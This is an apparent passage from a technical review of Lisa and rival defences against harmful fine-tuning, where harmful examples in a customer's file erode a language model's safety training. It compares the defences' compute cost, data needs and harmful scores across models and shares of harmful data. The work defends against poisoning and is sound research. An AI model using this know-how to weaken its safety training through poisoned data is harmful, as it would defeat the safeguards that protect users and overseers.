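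A provider could use the same rule to choose between alignment data and user data. But if a tenth of the steps used alignment data, the theorem would guarantee convergence to a compromise that gives safety a weight of only 0.1. Random switching, like shorter cycles, does not remove the bias caused by an uneven split.

MAXRIGHT replaces the random choice with a comparison. At each step it computes how far each loss is above the lowest value reachable by training on that loss alone, multiplies the two gaps by λ and 1 − λ, and trains on the loss with the larger weighted gap. Evaluating both losses at every step takes a lot of compute, so a more efficient version does it every k steps. In between, it updates only the gap for the loss it is training on and reuses the old value of the other. The main experiments use k = 10. Fernando and colleagues give no convergence theorem for MAXRIGHT.

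The best value of each loss comes from a separate training run on that loss. A provider could measure the value for its alignment data once, but for every customer's file it would need an extra undefended run, or at least a rough guess at the result.

To test both methods, Fernando and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on 24,000 supervised examples and 6,000 preference pairs. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and used GPT-4 Turbo to judge how often the model's answer beat the dataset's preferred answer. "Mix" computed both losses at every step, and the sequential runs divided four passes between the two stages.

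| Measure | Sequential | Mix | ALRIGHT | MAXRIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%), λ = 0.25 | 57.19 | 81.88 | 88.28 | 86.56 |
| Win rate (%), λ = 0.5 | 65.62 | 84.22 | 85.78 | 86.09 |
| Win rate (%), λ = 0.75 | 59.38 | 88.42 | 87.34 | 83.75 |
| MMLU (%), λ = 0.25 | 73.18 | 73.45 | 74.66 | 72.35 |
| MMLU (%), λ = 0.5 | 72.80 | 73.40 | 72.65 | 73.42 |
| MMLU (%), λ = 0.75 | 72.68 | 72.29 | 75.50 | 74.24 |

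All three joint methods beat sequential training on win rate by at least 18 points. The MMLU results are much less clear. Fernando and colleagues write that ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT consistently surpass the baselines on MMLU, but ALRIGHT is slightly behind sequential training at λ = 0.5 and MAXRIGHT is behind it at λ = 0.25. MAXRIGHT's adaptive rule has no advantage over random choice in this table, although on the smaller Pythia-1B it came closest to the best value of both losses at once.

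The sequential runs scored worst on a test built from preference data, which is odd because they apparently did their supervised training first. One explanation is that the judge favours detailed answers, which the model learned to give from the supervised data and then partly forgot. In the published samples, the sequential model gives short, chatty replies while the others give fuller ones. None of these tests measures refusals after training on harmful data, so they support alternation as a way to limit forgetting in general but don't show whether it improves safety.

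Alternation was also faster than computing both losses at every step. Mix took over 50% longer than sequential training on Pythia-1B and up to 58% longer on Llama3-8B, while ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT added little or no time. Most of that saving would not carry over to BSO or Lisa. Mix is slow because DPO and supervised fine-tuning use different losses and data formats, which require two separate calculations. In BSO and Lisa, alignment data and user data both consist of prompts with target answers, so a provider can put them in the same batch with almost no extra computation.

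## Counting the cost in time, memory and data

Lisa makes each training step only slightly slower. It also adds steps, because a provider that wants a full run on the customer's data has to run the alignment steps as well. The provider has to spend this extra time on every customer's job.

### A thousand steps on one GPU

Huang and colleagues timed 1,000 training steps of each method on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), and recorded how much memory each method used.

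| Method | Time for 1,000 steps (s) | Extra time | GPU memory (GB) | Extra memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended fine-tuning | 115.53 | – | 47.97 | – |
| BSO | 119.22 | 3.2% | 50.85 | 2.88 |
| Lisa | 125.11 | 8.3% | 51.11 | 3.14 |

Lisa takes 5.89 seconds longer than BSO, or about 6 milliseconds more per training step, because of the proximal term. A GPU can do the arithmetic for a LoRA adapter in well under a millisecond, so most of the added time is probably software overhead from handling many small matrices one by one.

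BSO has no proximal term, so something else must cause its extra 3.69 seconds. Huang and colleagues do not discuss the cause, but the most likely one is that alignment examples are longer. An SST-2 example is one sentence with a one-word label, while a BeaverTails example usually has a full answer. If the timing used SST-2 and the default 100/900 split, an alignment step took about 0.152 seconds and a user step about 0.116. The difference could disappear for a customer whose own examples are long.

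Huang and colleagues attribute the extra 3.14 GB of memory to the stored checkpoint. But BSO, which doesn't need to store one, already uses 2.88 GB of that, which leaves about 0.26 GB for the proximal term. Longer alignment examples could explain the 2.88 GB, since peak memory depends on the longest batch the GPU has to process. The result for VLGuard, a baseline that mixes alignment examples into the user data, fits this explanation. VLGuard used only 48.48 GB, and it drew on 1,000 alignment examples instead of 10,000, so its longest example was probably shorter.

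Entesari and Fazlyab found an even smaller overhead on Qwen 3.5 4B with an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. The median step took 138.6 milliseconds with Lisa and 136.8 without it, and Lisa used 0.28 GB more memory. They measured only 25 steps, after five warm-up steps, and their alignment state lasts 100 steps, so the measurement probably covers part of one alignment state and no switch between states.

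### Counting the customer's steps

These comparisons hold the total number of steps fixed, so they leave out the user steps that the alignment state displaces. Suppose the provider still owes the customer N user steps. It needs N/K2 cycles of K1 + K2 steps each, so the total grows by a factor of

(K1 + K2)/K2 = 1 + K1/K2.

This is about 1.11 at 100/900, 2 at 500/500 and 10 at 900/100. It depends only on the ratio, so a 10/90 split gives the same figure as 100/900, though it requires copying the checkpoint more often.

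For the standard job of 20,000 steps, undefended fine-tuning takes 20,000 × 0.11553 = 2,311 seconds, or 38.5 minutes. Lisa would take 2,502 seconds for the same number of steps, but only 18,000 of them would use user data. Lisa needs 22,222 steps, or 2,780 seconds, to complete 20,000 steps on user data at the 100/900 split. The overhead is then 20%, more than twice the published 8.3%.

| Alignment/user steps | Total steps for 20,000 user steps | Time with Lisa | Relative to undefended |
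|---|---|---|---|
| 100/900 | 22,222 | 46 minutes | 1.20 |
| 300/700 | 28,571 | 1 hour | 1.55 |
| 500/500 | 40,000 | 1 hour 23 minutes | 2.17 |
| 700/300 | 66,667 | 2 hours 19 minutes | 3.61 |
| 900/100 | 200,000 | 6 hours 57 minutes | 10.8 |

The table assumes the same average time per step at every split. If alignment steps are a third slower than user steps, the time in the last row rises to about 8.6 hours.

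The penalty adds little time by comparison. On SST-2, Lisa at 100/900 was slightly safer than BSO at 700/300. That BSO run would take about 2 hours 12 minutes to complete all the user steps, almost three times Lisa's 46 minutes. The safety results probably come from runs with a fixed total number of steps, so the comparison might not hold exactly, but the time difference leaves plenty of room for error.

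### The size of the stored checkpoint

Lisa stores only one checkpoint at a time, because each switch overwrites the previous one. With LoRA, the checkpoint is a copy of the adapter. A rank-8 adapter for Llama2-7B has about 4 million trained parameters if it covers two attention matrices in each layer, and about 20 million if it covers every large matrix. At four bytes each, these take up 17 to 80 MB. Calculating the penalty also creates temporary arrays of the same size, which may account for the rest of the 0.26 GB.

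With full fine-tuning, the checkpoint is a complete copy of the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it takes 14 GB at 16-bit precision or 28 GB at 32-bit. A common AdamW setup uses about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state, or about 112 GB, plus memory for the examples. The checkpoint would add 12.5% to 25% to that 112 GB, which is already more than one 80 GB GPU can hold.

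Rounding the checkpoint to bfloat16, the usual 16-bit format, may not be worth the memory it saves. Neighbouring bfloat16 values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and at a learning rate of 0.00001, AdamW needs roughly ten steps to move a weight that far. Rounding would therefore blur the small movements that the penalty should measure early in a state. A provider could instead keep the checkpoint in the computer's main memory, but would then have to send the whole copy to the GPU at every step.

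### Methods that compute two gradients per step

Several later defences calculate a safety gradient alongside the user gradient at every step. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes the part of the user gradient that conflicts with safety, while Entesari and Fazlyab correct the user gradient when a step would break a limit on lost safety. They timed their method, SafeGrad and AsFT on the same A100. AsFT penalises movement away from a direction associated with alignment. The last two columns below add Lisa's extra steps at 100/900, the split they used. The other methods need no such adjustment because they train on user data at every step.

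| Method | Time per step (ms) | GPU memory (GB) | Time per user step (ms) | Relative to undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended fine-tuning | 136.8 | 14.5 | 136.8 | 1.00 |
| Lisa | 138.6 | 14.8 | 154.0 | 1.13 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 282.2 | 16.7 | 282.2 | 2.06 |
| SafeGrad | 334.7 | 26.1 | 334.7 | 2.45 |
| AsFT | 525.6 | 16.1 | 525.6 | 3.84 |

The paper's own ratios are slightly lower, such as 2.38 for SafeGrad, because they compare examples per second instead of median step times. The throughput figures imply about four examples per step, although the stated batch size is ten. This discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking.

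Lisa is faster mainly because it calculates fewer safety gradients. At 100/900 it calculates one for every nine user gradients, whereas a two-gradient method calculates one for each. With an even split, Lisa would take about 277 milliseconds per user step, almost the same as the method of Entesari and Fazlyab. A provider that is willing to accept the running time of BSO or Lisa at 500/500 could therefore use a two-gradient method instead.

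SafeGrad's high memory use comes instead from running a second model, the original aligned one, to compare its outputs with those of the model being fine-tuned. Under LoRA, a provider could get the original outputs by temporarily switching the adapter off. This would avoid storing another copy of the weights but would still require the extra forward pass.

Yi and colleagues published a much less favourable figure for Lisa. They multiplied memory by running time for a job of 1,000 steps and obtained 7.32 GB-hours for undefended fine-tuning, 14.43 for SafeGrad without the reference model, 18.31 for Lisa and 27.71 for the full version of SafeGrad. Lisa therefore used 2.5 times as many GB-hours as undefended fine-tuning. The same calculation gives 1.15 times as many with Huang and colleagues' figures and about 1.03 times as many with Entesari and Fazlyab's.

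Yi and colleagues don't explain this result or state the step split they used for Lisa. An even split that still ran all the user steps would give a ratio of about 2.3 on the H100 figures, so a different split might explain most of the gap. They measured the full SafeGrad at 3.8 times undefended fine-tuning, which is fairly close to the 4.4 implied by the A100 figures. So Lisa's result is the outlier, and the lower estimates are more plausible for a 100/900 split.

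Combining both losses before calculating the gradient can save time. Entesari and Fazlyab describe a version of their method that does this and expect it to run about as fast as ordinary regularisation, but they give no timings. This version was also less safe than the original on two of three tasks.

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives timings for a single-pass method that learns how much weight each user example should have. A run of 20 passes took 0.64 hours, compared with 0.61 for plain fine-tuning, and used 0.12 GB more memory. These increases are surprisingly small for a method that uses an alignment batch as well as a user batch at every step. The paper's running-time analysis counts the work of updating the example weights but not of processing the additional batch. Providers should check the timings on their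 own hardware before relying on them.

### Paying again for every customer

The compute Lisa adds grows with the number of jobs, while a provider runs an alignment-stage defence only once. In the standard job at 100/900, Lisa adds about 470 seconds of H100 time if the customer gets all the promised steps. Ten thousand such jobs would need roughly 1,300 more GPU-hours.

For comparison, Hu and colleagues measured 1.95 hours on an H100 for Booster, a defence that simulates harmful training during the alignment stage. That figure apparently covers only the alignment stage, since Booster leaves user fine-tuning unchanged. Lisa's extra time would add up to more than that after 15 standard jobs. The break-even point could come sooner, because Booster replaces an ordinary alignment stage that the provider would have to run anyway. The two papers used different training settings, so 15 jobs is only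 a rough estimate, but any large fine-tuning service would pass it quickly.

Huang and colleagues say this extra computation is their method's main limitation. They consider a defence in the alignment stage better for both system and security reasons, though technically harder to build, and conclude that a complete solution needs work on both stages.

The recurring cost is still modest for a single customer, at about 40 cents for 470 seconds if an H100 costs $3 an hour. Choosing ρ separately for each customer would cost far more. Repeating the standard job with ρ = 0 to check whether the penalty has any effect takes another 44 minutes, and trying seven values takes over five hours. A provider would do better to choose ρ once for each type of task and model, and repeat runs only for jobs that go wrong.

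### How much alignment data

Lisa reuses the examples from the alignment stage, so the alignment data adds work mainly for a provider that has to write or check the examples itself. A larger set doesn't lengthen training, because the running time depends on the share of alignment steps, not on how often the examples repeat.

Some rival methods need very few alignment examples. Yi and colleagues found that 20 were enough for SafeGrad when it trained on the aligned model's full output probabilities. With only ten, this version had a harmful score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for a version trained on the answers alone. The answers-only version needed at least 100 examples to become comparably safe. Lisa also trains on answers alone, so a few dozen examples may not be enough for it. Another rival method, from Hu and colleagues, kept the harmful score below 2 with 100 examples.

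The number of different examples is also a poor guide to how much alignment training a model gets. Huang and colleagues gave VLGuard 1,000 alignment examples to match Lisa's computation. Over 20 passes, VLGuard processes 20,000 examples, counting repeats, which is about twice as many as Lisa's alignment state processes in 20 cycles. The comparison therefore seems to favour VLGuard in the amount of alignment training, although Lisa has ten times as many different examples.

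Hu and colleagues argue that Lisa needs more alignment data as the harmful ratio p rises, because it cannot reduce the influence of harmful examples, but they did not test it with alignment sets of different sizes. If they are right, the provider would probably need more alignment steps as well as more examples. Training on one alignment example for every harmful one requires K1 = p·K2, which multiplies the number of steps by 1 + p. The default split roughly achieves this when p is 10%, with 500 alignment examples and about 450 harmful ones per cycle. At 30%, the provider would need 270 alignment steps for every 900 user steps, but it has to choose the split without knowing p.

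## Results as the share of harmful data rises

A provider doesn't know the harmful ratio of a customer's file in advance, so it needs a defence that works across a range of ratios. Researchers have tested Lisa at ratios from 0 to 100%. When the file contains harmful data, models fine-tuned with Lisa are usually safer than models fine-tuned without a defence, but the amount of damage Lisa prevents varies widely and tends to shrink as the ratio rises.

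A simple measure makes the results easier to compare. If B is the aligned baseline, U the harmful score after undefended fine-tuning and D the score with a defence, the share of the damage prevented is

(U − D)/(U − B).

### The original results

Huang and colleagues published the first results in 2024, using Llama2-7B with SST-2 as the customer's task. They ran Lisa at its default settings, with ρ = 1 and a 100/900 split. The aligned baseline was 33.9.

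| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Lisa | Damage prevented | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49.1 | 36.6 | 82% | 95.30 | 95.18 |
| 10% | 51.6 | 40.2 | 64% | 94.95 | 94.84 |
| 20% | 52.5 | 42.6 | 53% | 95.76 | 94.61 |
| 30% | 53.6 | 43.6 | 51% | 95.30 | 94.04 |
| 50% | 52.2 | 44.4 | 43% | 90.94 | 88.65 |
| 70% | 51.7 | 45.1 | 37% | 89.33 | 89.11 |
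| 90% | 53.2 | 45.3 | 41% | 89.68 | 88.07 |
| 100% | 52.6 | 44.1 | 45% | 20.87 | 13.65 |

Lisa prevents about four fifths of the damage at a harmful ratio of 5% and about half at 30%. At ratios above 50%, it prevents near 40% of the damage, and the differences between rows are too small to mean much. Accuracy stays within about two points of the undefended model's in every row except the last, where the file contains no sentiment examples.

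Huang and colleagues don't report repeated runs with different random seeds, but their paper gives three scores for what appears to be the same Lisa run at a harmful ratio of 10%: 40.2, 40.9 and 37.3. The last comes from the experiment with data filters, where the undefended score was also lower, at 46.2. If the baseline was again 33.9, Lisa prevented 72% of the damage in that experiment at a ratio of 10%, compared with 40% at a ratio of 50% and 36% at a ratio of 100%. The decline appears in both sets of runs, but any single percentage could easily be off by ten percentage points.

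The size of the file matters as well as the share of harmful data. With 10% harmful data, Lisa's score was 34.8 for a file of 1,000 examples, 35.4 for 3,000 and 40.2 for 5,000. A larger file contains more harmful examples and also takes longer to train on, with 20 cycles for 5,000 examples and four for 1,000. Across the two experiments, Lisa's scores follow the number of harmful examples fairly closely. They were between 34.8 and 36.6 with 100 to 300 harmful examples, 40.2 with 500 and 43.6 with 1,500. A provider can therefore infer little about a large file with 10% harmful data from a result on a small one. Small files also gave Lisa less time to learn the task, and its accuracy with 1,000 examples was 91.28%, against 95.07% without a defence.

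### Other models and tasks in the same paper

Huang and colleagues also varied the model and the task while keeping the share of harmful data at 10%. One task, AG News, is to sort news articles into four topics.

| Model | Task | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-2.7B | GSM8K | 53.8 | 35.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
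| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 52.3 | 36.8 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GSM8K | 46.9 | 36.7 | 24.3 | 28.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 93.92 | 95.99 |
| Mistral-7B | AG News | 52.4 | 40.5 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Mistral-7B | AlpacaEval | 38.5 | 33.1 | 45.63 | 41.35 |

Lisa lowers the harmful score in every row. On Llama2-7B it prevents 84% of the damage with GSM8K, compared with 64% with SST-2. Since Lisa also makes Llama2-7B and Opt-2.7B less accurate on GSM8K, at least some of the extra safety there may come from the models learning less of everything in the customer's file. This can't explain the result for Mistral-7B, which became more accurate.

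Huang and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 harmless Alpaca examples that an earlier method had selected as especially likely to damage safety. The harmful score rose from 33.9 to 34.6 without a defence and stayed at 33.9 with Lisa. The data did so little damage that the test couldn't show much about the defence. If the run made the usual 20 passes, it also lasted only 400 steps, so Lisa would have stopped partway through its first user state.

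### A chat model with its own safety training

Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla (2025) built *SafeTuneBed*, a toolkit for comparing defences under common conditions, and used Lisa as one example. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, on seven tasks, including sentiment, mathematics, dialogue summaries and general instructions. Harmful BeaverTails examples made up 0, 5 or 30% of each fine-tuning file. They kept ρ = 1, shortened the cycle for four tasks and averaged the results over three seeds.

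The test prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, whereas most tests of Lisa use prompts from the same dataset as the harmful training examples. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained none of the refusal phrases on a fixed list, such as "I cannot". As the harmful ratio rose from 0 to 30%, the success rate rose from 13% to over 62% with plain LoRA and from 17% to 49% with Lisa. These figures appear to be the lowest and highest values across the seven tasks, so they don't describe the change on any one task.

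The results on individual tasks vary widely. After training on Alpaca with 30% harmful data, attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time with Lisa and 38.5% with plain LoRA. GPT-4o mini rated the answers' harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.01 with Lisa and 3.53 without it. The schedule may have helped Lisa here. One pass over Alpaca takes about 783 steps and a cycle lasted 750, so the run probably ended with about 30 steps on alignment data rather than on user data.

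On clean data, Lisa did worse than plain LoRA. Attacks succeeded up to 39% of the time with Lisa, compared with 12% to 25% for plain LoRA and Vaccine, a defence that makes the model more robust during the alignment stage. Some of this gap could come from how Hossain and colleagues counted successful attacks, since they included harmless answers that lacked a refusal phrase. But Lisa's harmfulness ratings were also higher, reaching 3.04, compared with at most 2.64 for the other two methods.

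A more likely reason is that the safe BeaverTails answers were a poor match for the refusals Llama-2-7b-chat had already learned. In the original experiment, the provider had aligned the model on the same data that Lisa used later, and Lisa's score on a clean file was only 0.3 points above the undefended model's. Adding Lisa to a well-aligned chat model could therefore make it less safe for the many customers who upload nothing harmful. A provider should compare the model with and without Lisa on clean files before turning it on for everyone.

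Hossain and colleagues found no loss of general ability. Accuracy on MMLU stayed at about 46% with or without Lisa, and scores on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation, stayed between 6.8 and 7.0 out of 10. Neither benchmark measures how well the model learned a customer's task, where Lisa had previously reduced accuracy.

### Reruns at ten per cent

The life-cycle survey by Li and colleagues includes a rerun of Lisa on small models from 2024 and 2025. They mixed 200 harmful BeaverTails examples into 2,000 SST-2 examples and trained with LoRA for 20 passes. In the text they write that Lisa lowered the harmful score by 5.5 to 12.5 points across five models. Their results table lists only three:

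| Model | Harmful score, undefended | Harmful score, Lisa | Accuracy, undefended (%) | Accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 89.0 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 90.0 | 77.5 | 53.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.5 | 79.5 | 53.0 | 52.8 |

The drops in the table range from 9.0 to 12.5 points, so the 5.5 figure must belong to one of the two missing models. Li and colleagues also write that Lisa helped instruction-tuned models more than their untuned versions, but the rows needed to check this are missing too.

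The accuracy figures are a bigger problem, because three different models all score exactly 53.0% on SST-2 after undefended fine-tuning, and guessing would get about half right. Either the models did not learn the task or the scoring failed to recognise their answers. This experiment therefore does not support the survey's conclusion that Lisa leaves accuracy largely unaffected. The harmful scores are more useful, although the survey gives no aligned baseline for them. Lisa lowered them, but more than three quarters of the answers were still harmful.

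Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,000 examples per task (700 for AlpacaEval) and the same harmful ratio of 10%. Lisa lowered the average harmful score over four tasks from 70.70 without a defence to 52.45. The biggest drop was again on GSM8K, from 71.1 to 40.4, but accuracy on that task also fell, from 82.8% to 72.2%. On SST-2, the harmful score fell from 67.8 to 52.5 with hardly any loss of accuracy. Their runs lasted less than one full cycle, so a single alignment state and the penalty must have provided all the protection.

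### Three newer models at several ratios

Entesari and Fazlyab ran the most thorough independent test, varying the share of harmful data on three tasks and repeating every run with three seeds. They aligned each model on 5,000 safe BeaverTails examples, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 user examples for 20 passes. They measured the harmful score on 700 prompts and accuracy on 200 test examples per task. They ran Lisa for about two cycles with a penalty of ρ = 0.01, which is too weak to matter much, so their results mostly test alternation alone.

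Qwen 3.5 4B had an aligned baseline of 35.0. The table gives its average harmful scores, converted to percentages.

| Harmful ratio | SST-2, undefended | SST-2, Lisa | AG News, undefended | AG News, Lisa | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 42.5 | 39.5 | 43.4 | 39.8 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| 10% | 43.7 | 42.1 | 44.5 | 41.3 | 51.0 | 42.9 |
| 25% | 51.6 | 44.7 | 51.7 | 47.6 | 60.5 | 48.7 |
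| 50% | 54.6 | 48.9 | 54.5 | 51.0 | 63.7 | 53.2 |

Lisa has the lower score in all twelve comparisons, so it helps to some extent. On AG News, the share of damage it prevents falls steadily, from 43% at a ratio of 5% to 18% at 50%. On SST-2, the share falls from 40% to 18%, rises to 42% and then falls to 29%. This pattern is probably noise, because the scores of individual SST-2 runs had standard deviations of 1.8 to 5.1 points. The 1.6-point difference at 10% is therefore meaningless on its own, and only the difference at 25% is clearly larger than chance would explain.

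On GSM8K the share stays between 37% and 51%, but the model pays for it in accuracy:

| Harmful ratio | GSM8K accuracy, undefended (%) | GSM8K accuracy, Lisa (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5 | 37.7 |
| 10% | 66.5 | 37.2 |
| 25% | 66.0 | 31.3 |
| 50% | 63.3 | 29.0 |

The aligned model solved 17.0% of the math problems before fine-tuning. At a harmful ratio of 5%, undefended training raised this by 49.5 points and Lisa raised it by 20.7, so Lisa prevented 58% of the useful learning. It also prevented 42% of the damage to safety. At a harmful ratio of 50%, it prevented 74% of the useful learning and 37% of the damage. On this model and task, Lisa therefore prevented a larger share of the learning than of the damage. Much of the learning was already lost at 5%, so a large amount of harmful data can't be the reason.

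### The larger models

Entesari and Fazlyab tested two larger models at a harmful ratio of 50%. The first column shows scores for the models as released by their developers, before the extra alignment stage.

| Model | As released | Aligned baseline | SST-2, undefended | SST-2, Lisa | GSM8K, undefended | GSM8K, Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 43.0 | 35.0 | 54.6 | 48.9 | 63.7 | 53.2 |
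| Qwen 3.5 9B | 43.4 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 61.2 | 68.1 | 62.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3 | 78.6 | 91.0 | 88.7 | 89.4 | 84.8 |

The alignment stage made the two larger models less safe. As released, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 55.3% of the prompts, and this rose to 78.6% after training on the safe examples. Both models are instruction-tuned and already refuse some requests, while BeaverTails includes many direct answers that its labellers judged safe. Training on those answers may teach the models to answer requests they used to refuse.

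Lisa's alignment state trains on the same examples, so it pulls the model back towards 78.6 rather than 55.3. Relative to the poor baseline, Lisa prevented 19% of the damage to Llama on SST-2, 12% on AG News and 43% on GSM8K. On Qwen 3.5 9B, it prevented between 44% and 49% on all three tasks. Unlike the 4B model, both larger models solved more GSM8K problems with Lisa than without it, so the method does not always reduce accuracy. A provider that saw these baselines should replace the alignment data before choosing a defence.

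### Rival methods in the same test

The same experiments include several competing methods. The table shows harmful scores for Qwen 3.5 4B on SST-2 at each ratio of harmful data, then the harmful score and accuracy on GSM8K at a ratio of 10%.

| Method | SST-2, 5% | SST-2, 10% | SST-2, 25% | SST-2, 50% | GSM8K, 10%: harmful score | GSM8K, 10%: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 42.5 | 43.7 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 51.0 | 66.5 |
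| Vaccine | 57.5 | 60.4 | 66.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Booster | 46.4 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 66.5 | 58.7 | 45.0 |
| SaLoRA | 43.0 | 46.7 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 51.0 | 66.7 |
| Lisa | 39.5 | 42.1 | 44.7 | 48.9 | 42.9 | 37.2 |
| SafeGrad | 37.7 | 39.3 | 41.5 | 44.5 | 41.8 | 60.0 |
| AsFT | 37.8 | 37.4 | 36.0 | 37.1 | 36.6 | 13.3 |
| SafeLoRA | 35.1 | 36.1 | 36.4 | 36.3 | 36.1 | 13.7 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 31.1 | 32.5 | 33.9 | 34.0 | 38.9 | 38.2 |

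SafeGrad does better than Lisa in every column. On GSM8K it is about as safe and solves 60.0% of the problems, compared with Lisa's 37.2%. AsFT and SafeLoRA, which restrict the directions in which the adapter can change the model, have nearly the same harmful score at every ratio. But on GSM8K both score below the model's 17.0% accuracy before fine-tuning, so they stay safe there by not learning the task. SaLoRA, which removes a safety-related direction from each update, is no safer than undefended training.

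Vaccine and Booster do worse than no defence. Both change the alignment stage, and both used 20 passes over the safe examples, compared with three for the other methods. The comparison doesn't include their scores before training on user data, so it's unclear whether they failed to protect against the harmful examples or started from a worse model. The second explanation is plausible, because ordinary training on the safe examples had already made two models less safe.

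The method of Entesari and Fazlyab has the lowest scores on SST-2, and its GSM8K accuracy at 10% is about the same as Lisa's. But their method had an advantage, because they tried various settings for it on this model with SST-2 at a ratio of 50%, while Lisa ran with a penalty (ρ) a hundred times weaker than its published default. Lisa might have done considerably better on SST-2 with ρ set to 5 or 10.

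### Why protection weakens

Lisa probably weakens for the same reason as BSO: the user states contain more harmful examples, but the alignment states get no longer. To put a number on this, let h_task be the loss on a customer's ordinary examples and h_harm the loss on the harmful ones. The user loss is then

h = (1 − p)·h_task + p·h_harm.

Alternation approximately minimises K1·f + K2·h, so the alignment data has a weight of K1 and the harmful examples have a weight of pK2, where p is their share of the user data. With K1 = 100 and K2 = 900, the harmful examples have 9p times the weight of the alignment data, which is 0.45 times at p = 5%, 0.9 times at 10%, and 4.5 times at 50%.

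The model with a single weight shows how the penalty changes this. Suppose the alignment loss is lowest at 0, the harmful examples pull the weight towards 1 and the customer's ordinary examples don't affect it. The user loss is then p(w − 1)²/2. In the earlier formulas, only the user state's factor changes, to

b = (ρ + p·r^K2)/(p + ρ), with r = 1 − 0.001(p + ρ).

Starting from 0, the weight ends up at the following values after 20,000 steps at 100/900:

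| Harmful ratio | Undefended | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

As the share of harmful data, p, rises, undefended training soon reaches the harmful minimum and stays there. The defended weight keeps moving towards that minimum, so the gap between the defended and undefended weights narrows. At ρ = 1, the defence prevents 64% of the movement when p is 5% and 22% when p is 50%. A stronger penalty lowers the weight at every p, but the weight still rises with p.

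The original results have a similar shape. The undefended score is almost flat from 10% upwards, while Lisa's climbs. However, Lisa's score levels off at around 45 and the toy weight doesn't, perhaps because the harmful score only counts whether each answer crosses a threshold, so a model can keep getting worse without its score rising.

### Gentle or steep decline

Hossain and colleagues conclude that Lisa degrades more gracefully than the other methods they tested. Entesari and Fazlyab describe most regularisation-based defences, the group that includes Lisa, as leaving harm well above the aligned level when half the data is harmful. Both descriptions can fit the same results, because the first compares Lisa with other methods and the second compares harm with the aligned level.

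In the original SST-2 experiment, Lisa's score rises by 8.7 points from a clean file to a harmful ratio of 30%, while the undefended model's score rises by 19.0, so Lisa looks much more stable. From 5% to 30%, Lisa appears to degrade faster, rising by 7.0 points compared with 4.5, because the undefended model has already suffered most of its damage by 5%. Lisa is still safer at every ratio above zero.

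The experiments also differ in more basic ways. Four of them used SST-2 with about 10% harmful data, and their results still range from a large improvement to almost none:

| Study | Model | User examples | Undefended | Lisa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Llama2-7B | 5,000 | 51.6 | 40.2 | 11.4 |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1,000 | 67.8 | 52.5 | 15.3 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | about 2,000 | 90.0 | 77.5 | 12.5 |
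| Entesari and Fazlyab | Qwen 3.5 4B | 1,000 | 43.7 | 42.1 | 1.6 |

The first three kept Lisa's original settings, as far as their descriptions show, and found differences of 11 to 15 points. The last used ρ = 0.01 and found a difference of 1.6 points. The original sweep had the same difference at that value, with Lisa scoring 50.0 and undefended training 51.6. The exact match is a coincidence, but the small difference in both cases suggests that the weak penalty explains much of the disagreement. The short runs and the different model could account for the rest.

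The share of answers counted as harmful also depends on how a study measures harm. Entesari and Fazlyab count an answer as harmful if the moderation model gives it a probability of harm above 0.4. For Lisa on SST-2 at a ratio of 50%, the median probability was 0.392, just below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.65, only about a quarter of the answers would count as harmful instead of about half. A keyword test like the one on AdvBench instead counts every answer without a refusal as harmful.

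In the same runs, the worst tenth of answers had a probability of harm above 0.845 with Lisa, compared with 0.890 after undefended training and 0.738 for the aligned model. Lisa therefore prevented less than a third of the increase in this threshold that undefended training caused, about the same share as for the harmful score.

### Designing a better test

To find out how Lisa would perform on its own service, a provider should first measure the harmful score of the released model, the aligned model and a model fine-tuned on clean data, with and without the defence. These runs would catch two problems that tests on harmful files can miss: alignment data that makes the model worse and a defence that hurts honest customers. The provider can then test shares of harmful data such as 5, 10, 30 and 50%, keeping the file size fixed so that the length of the run doesn't change.

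Three runs per method, each with a different seed, can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more if individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, as they roughly do in the experiments of Entesari and Fazlyab. Detecting a 5-point difference four times out of five requires about ten runs per method. At the speed they measured, ten runs of 2,000 steps take about 46 minutes of training on one A100, plus the time to generate and score the answers. Adding test prompts would not remove the need for more runs, because most of the variation comes from training.

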